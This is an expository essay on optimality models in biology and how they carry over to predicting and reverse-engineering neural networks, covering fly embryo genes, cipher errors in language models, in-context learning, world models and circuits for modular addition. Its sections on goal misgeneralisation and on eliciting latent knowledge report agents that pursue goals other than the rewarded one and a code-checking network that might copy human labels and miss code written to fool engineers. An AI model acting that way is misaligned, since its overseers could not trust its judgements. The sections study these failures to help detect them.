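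The best network near the real one provided 4.2 bits. Its bands of activity and amount of random variation were very similar to those in real embryos. In this network, *hunchback* and *knirps* strongly repress each other, as do *giant* and *Krüppel*. Geneticists had already inferred both relationships from experiments on flies. When the researchers also optimized how fast the genes' products spread through the embryo, the best speeds covered a broad range around the measured one.

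In the preprint of the paper, Sokolowski, Gregor and colleagues (2023) list three mismatches between the predicted and measured patterns, including a double peak of *giant* activity near the front and a bump of *hunchback* activity at the very back. These mismatches remained even when they fitted all the free parameters directly to the measured pattern, so they probably come from the simplified equations rather than from the assumption that the network is optimal.

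To help their search, the researchers first added a weak pull towards the real pattern, then removed the pull and checked that the resulting network was still at an optimum. In other runs, they started from random numbers with no pull. These runs repeatedly found networks with bands much like the fly's, but also many networks that provided about as much information with quite different bands. The principle therefore explains why the fly has a network this good, but not why it has this particular one. Which one it has may depend on the fly's ancestry, or on some further advantage that the model leaves out. Early work on related insects suggests that some have the same bands in shifted or swapped positions.

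A good network is very unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers tried more than 1.5 million random networks and estimated that the chance of one reaching 4 bits was far below one in a million.

They also asked why there are four genes. No network with one or two genes could reach 4 bits, even with as many molecules as the four-gene networks. Networks with three genes could, but they always had places where the error rose above 5 to 10 per cent of the embryo's length. Four genes eliminated these places, and a fifth added little. Raytheon's engineers wanted this kind of answer when they asked what the extra memory registers were for. But the answer assumes that precision along the whole embryo mattered to the fly's ancestors, and the researchers acknowledge that all their results depend on having chosen the right quantity to maximise.

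### Letting the data decide how optimal a system is

Most traits are neither perfect nor random. In *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021) developed a method for measuring where a system falls between these extremes. It resembles the earlier calculation about a careful or careless designer, but uses the data to estimate how careful the designer was, which the analyst previously had to guess.

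They begin with a utility *U*(*θ*), which measures how well a system with parameters *θ* would do a proposed job. Before looking at the data, they assign each possible *θ* a probability proportional to

e^(*βU*(*θ*))

where *β* is the strength of the assumption that the system is optimal. Suppose that a neuron could have one of three settings, with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. If *β* is 0, each setting has a probability of one third. If *β* is 4, the probabilities are about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, and if *β* is 12, the best setting has a probability above 0.99. Bayes' rule then combines these probabilities with the measurements. With enough data, the measurements can overrule any finite *β*, and the researchers can work out which *β* makes the data most probable.

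The researchers applied the method to 250 neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. According to one theory, these neurons are for representing natural images sparsely, which means that each neuron is nearly silent most of the time and occasionally responds strongly. The researchers generated a million random patterns of sensitivity to light, and counted a neuron as passing if it did better at sparse representation than 95 per cent of them. About 12 neurons would pass by chance, but 204 passed. On a scale where 0 is the random average and 1 is the best possible, the whole group scored 0.69.

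The neurons behind that average fell into three groups with very different scores. There were 135 neurons that scored 0.94, 95 that scored 0.52 and 20 that scored about 0. A biologist who looked only at the first group might conclude that evolution had built nearly perfect sparse coders, but the last group gives no evidence of this. The researchers suggest that the lower-scoring groups may face additional constraints or serve a different function. A set of neurons might also work best as a whole when some of its members score poorly on this measure.

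The method can also count against a proposed function. Młynarski and colleagues tested two possible functions of 117 cells in rat retinas. The first was to signal the difference between the current light and the light predicted from the recent past, and the cells scored 0.85 on it. The second was to transmit as much information as possible about the light at each moment. For this function the best estimate of *β* was negative, so the cells did worse than random settings would. An engineer who finds a thick wire often has no comparable way to choose between two good reasons for its thickness.

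In a third test, they asked whether neurons in the worm *C. elegans* are in the right places to keep their connections to muscles and sense organs short. The neurons scored above 0.9. But the theory didn't specify how quickly the penalty for a connection rises with its length, so the researchers estimated this from the worms. The penalty rose with roughly the length to the power of 1.6 for muscles and 1.9 for sense organs, but only 0.5 for connections between neurons. Needing a different rule for each type of connection makes the theory less convincing, though one adjustable number gives little freedom when there are 126 neurons to place.

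All three tests score a system by comparing it with random settings, but nobody thinks a monkey's neurons would have random settings if selection had never favoured sparse coding. Development might still produce orderly patterns, and experience during the monkey's life can also shape them. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system does a job well, but weaker evidence that selection made it do so.

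### Whether a good fit reveals a function

Camouflage illustrates the objection in *Perverse Engineering* that traits with the same function need not share any property that reveals it. A hare's white winter coat, a flounder's speckles and a stick insect's twig-like body have little in common except that they make the animal hard to see, so nobody could write a general test for camouflage based on the animal alone.

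Optimality models don't need a general test. Laughlin predicted the particular curve that a neuron for transmitting information would have in the fly's surroundings, and a fly that lived among different contrasts should have a different curve. The objection does succeed against inferring a function from structure alone. Also, even a close match concerns only how a trait performs now, and a trait may perform well at something that had no part in its spread.

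Biologists can sometimes test the history directly by watching selection happen. In an experiment reported in 1980, John Endler kept guppies, small fish whose males have coloured spots, in ponds with either coarse or fine gravel. In ponds with dangerous predators, the males' spots evolved over several generations to match the size of the gravel, which made the fish harder to see. In ponds without dangerous predators, the spots evolved to differ in size from the gravel and the males stood out, presumably because females preferred males they could see easily. No one has a comparable record for the fly's eye or the stegosaurus.

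Richardson doesn't reject reverse engineering outright. He distinguishes several ways in which biologists use engineering design to assess adaptation, and holds that the plausibility of each application depends on how the biologist derived and developed the model. This seems right, and it explains why some of the cases above are more convincing than others. Laughlin derived a curve from the surroundings and then looked at the neuron. Suppose instead that a biologist notices that stegosaurus plates are broad and thin, like radiators, and builds a model in which the plates are good at losing heat. The calculations may be correct, but we would expect the plates to fit the model because their shape suggested it.

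A biologist can also make a failed model succeed by changing its constraints. In the dung-fly example, the invented curve gives a best time of exactly 36 minutes if searching and guarding take 103 minutes instead of 156. If nobody had measured how long searching and guarding take, a biologist could have chosen whatever figure made the flies look optimal. Młynarski and colleagues warn that researchers often adjust constraints by hand until the predictions look right, which amounts to fitting the data without admitting it. They recommend estimating unknown constraints openly, together with *β*, so that the result shows the uncertainty. They concede that this doesn't help if the utility is too flexible, because almost any system is optimal for some utility.

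Changing a constraint after a model fails can be justified, because sometimes the analyst has missed part of the problem, which is one of Lewens's four explanations of a disappointing design. The new constraint should make predictions that the biologist can check separately. The revised dung-fly model does this by predicting a difference between large and small males, which the original average could not reveal. A shorter search time, chosen only to close the gap, would predict nothing new and would contradict Parker's measurements.

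### Design reasoning without adaptation

Some biologists use optimality models without making any claim about natural selection. *Design sans adaptation* (Green, Levy and Bechtel 2014) discusses researchers who borrow methods from engineering to find general principles of how living things work. They calculate the best design to understand how a system's organisation lets it do something, and they treat how the system evolved as a separate question. In the terms used for artefacts, this is Lewens's weak reverse engineering, and the functions they find are causal roles.

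*Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* describes how optimising models can help neuroscientists who have more measurements than they can interpret. In many animals' eyes, neighbouring light-sensitive cells partly suppress one another's signals. To test whether this helps an animal judge how fast things are moving, researchers can optimise a model eye for that task and see whether the suppression appears. If it does, they have a strong reason to think that it helps, even if it originally spread for another reason, such as sharpening edges.

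Sokolowski and colleagues applied the same method to the fly embryo. When they removed one of the mother's three signals from their model and optimised everything else again, the modelled embryo lost only a moderate amount of information, because the genes' effects on one another could compensate. Losing a signal was much more damaging when the genes could not affect one another. Disabling a signal in a real embryo shows how much the fly depends on it now, because the rest of the network stays as it was, whereas the calculation estimates how well flies could have managed if they had never had the signal.

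## Predicting a neural network's behaviour from its training task

A biologist who builds an optimality model has to guess which quantity selection favoured. Neural networks require less guesswork, because engineers chose the training objective and usually the examples as well. If training optimises, someone who knows the objective and the examples should be able to predict much of what the network will do without looking inside it, as Laughlin did when he derived a neuron's response curve from natural scenes.

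### Errors that next-word prediction should cause

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training task of large language models to predict their behaviour. They compare this approach to predicting that a bird that buries seeds will have a good spatial memory. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year, and they do better on memory tests than scrub jays, which depend less on buried food. A language model is trained to predict the next word of Internet text. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that it should therefore do worse when the right answer is improbable text, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter.

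One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". The reason to expect trouble comes from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer except the correct one, so the second factor makes no difference. An imperfect decoder gives some weight to wrong answers too. Suppose the decoding alone favours the right answer over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong one is 100 times as common in ordinary text. The odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a language model should make the mistakes this calculation would produce, not that it carries out the calculation.

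The test used 100 probable sentences from a news site. Replacing some of their words with unlikely ones of the same length produced 100 less probable sentences, and shuffling the words of those produced 100 very improbable ones. When each letter was shifted 13 places along the alphabet, OpenAI's GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, decoded 51 per cent of the probable sentences and 13 per cent of the very improbable ones.

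They also predicted that language models would do worse on tasks that rarely appear online. People on Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea. The other 22 shifts are rare. On the probable sentences, GPT-4 scored 82 per cent with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3, at least 50 per cent with a shift of 13, and under 3 per cent with every other shift. Its wrong answers could still be fluent English. It decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" correctly with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

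An engineer who assumed that GPT-4 had one part for counting along the alphabet would have expected a shift of 2 to be about as easy as a shift of 1 or 3, but GPT-4 got only 2 per cent right with a shift of 2. This failure was easier to predict from the training data than from the logic of the task. However, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, even though 13 was by far the most common shift in the sample of web text that McCoy and colleagues checked. They suggest that GPT-4's actual training data may have had a different mix of documents.

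Some rare tasks might be harder than common ones, but the difficulty of reversing an order doesn't explain why GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80 per cent accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with only 32 per cent. When it sorted numbers, it scored 82 per cent for ascending order and 80 per cent for descending order. People write about those two orders about equally often, whereas alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order in web text.

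McCoy and colleagues predicted only which of two cases would be harder. They chose tasks on which they expected GPT-4 to make errors, but they did not argue that language models could never do them. They also left out the later training on people's preferences because they conjectured that the much longer phase of next-word prediction mattered more.

### What happened when the training changed

OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason in steps before answering. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If training objectives shape behaviour, a new objective should change it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1.

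o1 was nearly as accurate on rare tasks as on common ones. GPT-4 had scored 76 per cent at forming a word from the first letters of other words, and 3 per cent at using their second letters. o1 scored 100 and 99.9 per cent. But it still used far more text in its hidden reasoning for the second-letter version, and it was again less accurate on rare tasks when the items were harder. For instance, when all the words in a list began with *i*, o1 was noticeably worse at sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order. It was also still much less accurate when the correct answer was improbable, decoding 92 per cent of the most probable messages and 47 per cent of the least probable.

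McCoy and colleagues conclude that a full analysis must consider every kind of optimisation that developers applied to a model. This is sensible, but it weakens the test, because reasoning training can explain any gap that closes and next-word prediction can explain any gap that remains. The approach did not predict which gap would close or by how much.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, showed some signs of the same bias towards ordinary text. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), it decoded a message correctly, but its output repeatedly expressed doubt about the answer because the result did not "make sense in English". It also failed to encode a message with a shift of 3.

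In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested several models on all 25 shifts. Asked to work step by step, GPT-4o scored 79.5 per cent, and o3-mini scored between 93.6 and 98.4 per cent depending on how much reasoning it did. The better models had therefore overcome GPT-4's near-total failure on 22 of the shifts by early 2025. However, Chen and colleagues used only seven-letter strings from the most probable group, so their scores don't show whether improbable answers were still harder. That question matters less for a model that can write and run a decoding program, a remedy McCoy and colleagues had suggested, because the program's output doesn't depend on how probable the message is.

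### Memorising and generalising

McCoy and colleagues predicted the direction of an effect, while Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predicted the size of one. The 2025 paper used small networks trained on artificial tasks to study in-context learning, a network's ability to pick up a pattern from the examples in its current input without any change to its weights.

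In one task, the network sees a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and has to predict the colour of the next one. During training, the balls always come from one of *D* urns, each with its own mixture of colours. The network can do well in two ways. It can memorise the training urns, work out which one the balls probably came from, and predict accordingly. Or it can generalise, treating every possible mixture as equally likely at the start and relying on the colours it has just seen.

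Suppose there are two training urns, one with 90 per cent red balls and one with 20 per cent, and the rest are blue. After two reds and a blue, the memorising strategy puts the chance that the next ball is red at 70 per cent, and the generalising strategy puts it at 60 per cent. Memorising is better for these urns. But if the balls come from a new urn in which half are red, then after enough draws the memorising strategy will give a probability close to 100 per cent that it is the 20 per cent urn, while the generalising strategy's estimate of the chance of red will be close to the correct 50 per cent.

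Networks that trained on many urns generalised, and networks that trained on few memorised. With a middling number, they generalised at first and switched to memorising later. This is puzzling if training does nothing except reduce errors, because memorising nearly always gives fewer errors on the training urns. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it by a trade-off between fit and complexity. A strategy gains as evidence accumulates that it predicts the training data well, and loses according to how complicated it is. In symbols, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

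*η* = *γN*^(1−*α*) × Δ*L* − ln 2 × (*K*_M^*β* − *K*_G^*β*)

Here *N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is how much the generalising strategy's average error on the training data exceeds the memorising strategy's. *K*_M and *K*_G are the complexities of memorising and generalising. In theory, a strategy's complexity is the length of the shortest program that carries it out. Nobody can compute this exactly, so the researchers compressed the code and data each strategy needs and used the smallest compressed size as an estimate. Memorising more urns requires more data, so *K*_M rises with *D*.

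The formula has three free parameters: *α* sets how quickly the evidence from further training diminishes, *β* sets how heavily complexity counts, and *γ* sets the overall weight of the evidence. The network's prediction should then be a mixture that gives memorising a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−*η*)) and generalising the rest.

To illustrate the switch with invented numbers, let *α* be 0.5, *γ* be 1, Δ*L* be 0.02 and the whole complexity term be 4. After 10,000 steps, *η* is 2 − 4 = −2, and memorising has a weight of 0.12. The weight rises to 0.5 after 40,000 steps and 0.98 after 160,000. If more urns doubled the complexity term to 8, the weight would not reach 0.5 until 160,000 steps. In practice it would take even longer, because remembering particular urns is less of an advantage when there are many of them.

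Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three parameters to some of the networks' predictions and tested the formula on others as well. They did this for the urns, line fitting and classification, and repeated it with networks of different sizes. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' predictions on the urns, explained 97 per cent of the variation in their outputs on the line-fitting task and matched 92 per cent of their classifications. The formula also correctly predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising rises faster than the number of urns, although the last two observed switches came later than predicted.

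This is by far the best evidence that one can predict a network's behaviour without looking inside it. The complexity term plays the same role as the cost of parts in the argument about General Electric, because it counts against storing every urn. But the researchers had to estimate the term's strength from the networks' behaviour, and it was weaker in wider networks, which memorised more. Nobody could therefore have calculated the switching point from the training objective and the urns alone.

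The researchers also knew the two candidate strategies beforehand, and tested the formula only on sequences like those in training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines a task in which each item of a sequence depends on the one before. There are four candidate strategies, because a network can memorise or generalise, and can do either using the frequencies of single items or of neighbouring pairs. When there were few training sequences to tell apart, the network briefly memorised using single items, then settled on memorising using pairs, which is the best strategy for that training data. A chatbot may have any number of strategies for answering a question, and there is no comparable list of them.

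### What a competent agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that doesn't depend on how engineers trained the network. They consider an agent that chooses actions to reach goals, and show that if it is good enough at enough goals, its choices reveal how its environment works. By a world model they mean estimates of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The theorem has several assumptions:

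- The environment has a finite number of states, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent can see the whole state, and always does the same thing given the same history and goal.
- For every goal with up to *n* stages, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. These goals include choices between one series of stages and another.

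If *P* is the true probability of some outcome, then anyone who can set the agent goals and watch what it does can calculate an estimate whose error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes. Someone tells it either to pull a blue lever and have the door open at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or to pull a red lever and have it open more than *k* times. A competent robot will pull red when *k* is 10 and blue when *k* is 60. The value of *k* at which it changes levers, about 30, shows how often the door opens.

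For an outcome with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.11 when *n* is 51 and about 0.03 when *n* is 501. The error can be larger relative to the probability when the outcome is rare. If the probability is 0.01 and *n* is 51, the error may be as large as 0.02, so the agent might never have learned that the outcome was possible.

Real agents will often violate the last assumption, because they are good at some goals and very bad at others. Richens and colleagues tested such an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It failed completely at some goals of every length, which makes the guarantee useless. But the average error of the recovered model was low, and it fell as the agent learned to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem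 to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state.

The theorem does not specify how the agent stores the model, because the procedure uses only the agent's choices, not the numbers inside it. An impossibly large table that listed the right action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions, though no part of the table would represent the environment. An engineer who knows only that an agent meets these conditions therefore can't conclude that some component has the function of representing the environment. Richens and colleagues also say that the theorem does not show whether the agent uses its model to plan.

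It also doesn't apply to every network that scores well in training, because it assumes competence at many goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its very next action and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. An agent that is optimal for only one reward falls between these cases. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) treats such an agent as having a partial model, and measures how much information its behaviour contains about its environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) adds that where an agent isn't competent, an incorrect model of the world can explain its behaviour as well as the correct one.

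### Different goals with the same score

The bigger obstacle to prediction is that different networks can earn the same training score. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a simple video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then placed it randomly, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

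Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. For example, an agent trained to get a coin in a game may ignore the coin, though its character may still bump into it on the way. In a replication with 100,000 training levels, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a simple baseline agent got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time. The trained agent did only 3.6 percentage points better, possibly just because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

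An analyst who knew the reward would have predicted that the agent would go to the coin. This would have been right in every training level and wrong as soon as the coin moved. The reason is clear from what training measures. If a situation *x* makes up a share *p*(*x*) of training, and the agent earns *r*(*x*) there on average, then its score is

Σ *p*(*x*) × *r*(*x*)

No training level had the coin in the middle, so the agent's behaviour on such a level could not affect its score. But the weights that training adjusted on ordinary levels also determine what the agent does on unusual ones, so its behaviour there is a by-product of that training. A training objective therefore predicts behaviour best on inputs like those in training. For other inputs, the analyst also needs to know which of the solutions that score equally well in training the network tends to learn.

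Langosco and colleagues suggest that these tend to be goals that are simpler, or that the agent gets to practise more often. In another of their games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained where keys were scarce, and when keys were later made plentiful, it went on collecting far more than it could use. They also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training objective did not favour colour over shape, so predicting this would have required knowledge of the network's own tendencies.

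Even "run to the end" did not quite describe the CoinRun agent. One part of it chose the actions and another estimated how much reward was coming. The estimates were highest when the character was touching the wall at the end of a level, so the researchers made the wall permeable to see whether the character would stop there. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it ran straight through and carried on to the right. The same training had led the part that chose the actions to move the character right, even though the other part estimated the most reward at the wall.

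Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about 59 per cent of the time, as in the replication, ignoring it in those levels loses only about 0.8 per cent of the total reward. Apparently that loss was enough to change what the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent also learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level.

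If the situations that reveal a wrong goal are rarer still, pursuing that goal may lose too little reward to affect training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can then pursue the wrong goal and still be very nearly optimal on average. It also proves that training can avoid this problem if, instead of maximising average reward, it minimises the agent's shortfall from the best possible reward in whichever situation makes that shortfall largest. Rare situations then count as much as common ones, but only if training can produce them.

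Researchers have more recently tried to predict behaviour directly. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learned to pursue one object, or first one object and then another. It aims to predict what an agent will do in unfamiliar environments from the agent's whole training history and from how that agent, or similar ones, behaved in familiar environments. The approach resembles biologists' comparisons of related species and uses much more than the final training objective.

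*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a case where the ambiguity is harder to remove. Suppose that engineers train a network to assess computer code, and that all their labels are correct. The network may learn to give the correct label, or it may learn to give the label a human engineer would give. Both earn a perfect score in training, but they differ on code written to fool engineers. To find out which the network had learned, the engineers could write deceptive code themselves and see how the network labelled it, which would be the equivalent of moving the coin. However, this would test only the tricks they had thought of.

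## Taking trained neural networks apart

When a network could have learned any of several solutions from its training, an engineer can look inside to find out which one it learned. In 2022 Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, compared this work to recovering a program from its compiled form. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) use the same comparison to explain the field in *Unboxing the Black Box*. The weights correspond to the compiled instructions, the network's fixed layout to the processor that runs them, and the numbers passing through its units to the program's variables. Like the professionals Votipka and colleagues watched, interpretability researchers have a working system without names or comments.

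Unlike a compiled game, a trained network has no human-written source code to recover, which weakens the comparison. A researcher who turns the weights into a readable program has to show that the network really works that way, without an original to check the program against.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Even the first step is hard, because the obvious parts, such as single units, often seem to have several jobs or to share one job with many other units.

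### Adding numbers on a circle

Researchers have come closest to completing all three steps on small networks that do arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For instance, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves 37, as it would on a clock with 113 hours. The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 512 units, or neurons, in its main layer. It received the numbers as 113 different symbols, with nothing to indicate their order. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got almost all the others right too.

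Its first layer places each number on a circle. The number *a* goes at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. If *k* is 1, the numbers go round in order, like the hours on a clock. If *k* is 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before. The layer stores the point's coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and the next layers do this with two identities from school trigonometry:

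cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here the angle is *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113 turns. Since 113 is prime, this is a whole number only if *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, so the right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less. The network never has to subtract 113, because 150 and 37 fall at the same point on the circle.

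With a single frequency, the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. If *k* is 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 steps of 14 places come to 112, one place short of a full circle. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up their scores. This table shows the calculation for 100 + 50. It gives each frequency equal weight, although the weights in the real network were only roughly equal.

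| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 45 (wrong by 8) | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 (wrong by 16) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer does better than 53. An answer that looks nearly right on one circle looks badly wrong on another.

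### What the removal tests showed

Nanda and colleagues got the idea from regular waves in the network's weights and activity, and then tested it. A sum of the five cosines, with their strengths fitted to the network, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its scores. A formula using only one frequency closely described 433 of the 512 neurons. When the researchers replaced those neurons' outputs with the formula's values, the error rose by just 3 per cent.

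They also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the error. Removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent, so the rest of the network's activity had been slightly increasing the error. When they removed only the cosine and sine patterns for the five frequencies from the neurons' combined output, the error rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

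Jonas and Kording had removed transistors from a processor to see what would stop working. The result from Nanda and colleagues is much more convincing, mainly because they knew what should happen before they removed anything, and their explanation could have failed either by including something that could be removed without harm or by leaving out something important.

None of these tests assumes that training optimises, and the same weights would have given the same results however they were produced. The assumption matters only when we ask why the network contains circles, and here the researchers had a record of the training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the pairs it was shown. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circles gradually formed, although the network still did badly on new pairs. Then the memorised answers faded, and by 14,000 passes the network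 could add almost any pair.

The training included a penalty on large weights, and adding with circles takes smaller weights than memorising. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never learned to add new pairs. The penalty thus discouraged unnecessary parts, as the cost of wire did in General Electric's widget. It didn't remove them all, since the first layer still contained a sixth frequency that the later layers barely used.

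The analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the network performed only one task. Nanda and colleagues doubted that it would extend to large models unless researchers could automate much of it.

### Clocks and pizzas

A network can also add in another way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on remainders after dividing by 59. Some used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Others put the numbers on circles but then took the *average* of the two points, which lies somewhere inside the circle:

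average = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The part in the last brackets depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre. The network only has to determine which line, or slice of the pizza, the average is on. It does this by doubling the angle, using the approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*. Its neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged, so two of them are enough to produce an absolute value. The Clock instead has to multiply, which a transformer can do through attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in its input.

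The score for an answer under the Pizza method is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The first factor is a weakness. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs average to the exact centre, although one sum is 8 and the other 10. A network left with only one circle got 32.8 per cent of answers right, because it takes several circles to distinguish sums that a single circle can't.

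The researchers also used this weakness to tell the two kinds of network apart. In a network whose attention they had fixed, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the researchers increased the role of attention, and wider networks switched at a higher level of attention. Both kinds got every answer right, so nobody could have told them apart by checking their answers.

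Most networks did neither cleanly. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that got every answer right arranged the numbers in neat circles, compared with about a tenth of the deeper networks. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later study.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem in number theory. Several numbers below 15 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and several leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, but only 11 does both. Similarly, each frequency favours a group of answers that are close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in every group.

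They also prove that a few frequencies are enough. If a network uses *m* frequencies chosen at random for a modulus *n*, then with probability at least *ρ* the right answer beats every other by more than *δm*, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1)

With *ρ* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and six are enough for a modulus ten times as large. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew with the modulus in the same slow way. An optimality model that only maximized the lead over wrong answers would have predicted all 56 frequencies for a modulus of 113, but Nanda and colleagues' network used five.

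Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They study all the neurons that share a representation as one group, and conclude that the two kinds of network carry out the same algorithm with equivalent representations. This seems to be partly a disagreement about how much detail an explanation needs. Two programs that sort a list by repeatedly merging shorter lists use the same algorithm, even if most of their instructions differ. But somebody who wants to know which sums a network answers with the least confidence can't ignore the Pizza's extra factor.

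### Explanations that pass the same tests

The dispute about clocks and pizzas concerns two explanations, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found tens of thousands for a much smaller network. That network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One can build this function from simpler logical steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

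The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could do the whole job alone, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logical steps that agreed with the neurons' activity. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the steps in each. To test a match, they ran the network on two inputs, copied some neurons' activity from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network used that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

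Widening the hidden layers from two neurons each to five raised the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

This proves that more than one explanation can pass these tests. It may exaggerate the problem for other networks, since "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs and an explanation can agree with all of them without getting much right. The circle explanation had to fit 12,769 pairs. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation did not single one out either.

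They point out that an engineer may not care which of two explanations to use if both correctly predict the result of every change the engineer might make. The choice matters more to someone who wants to say what a neuron is *for*, because the explanations assign it different jobs. The history of training may not help them choose, because training can't have favoured one explanation over the other if both agree about all the neuron's effects on the error.

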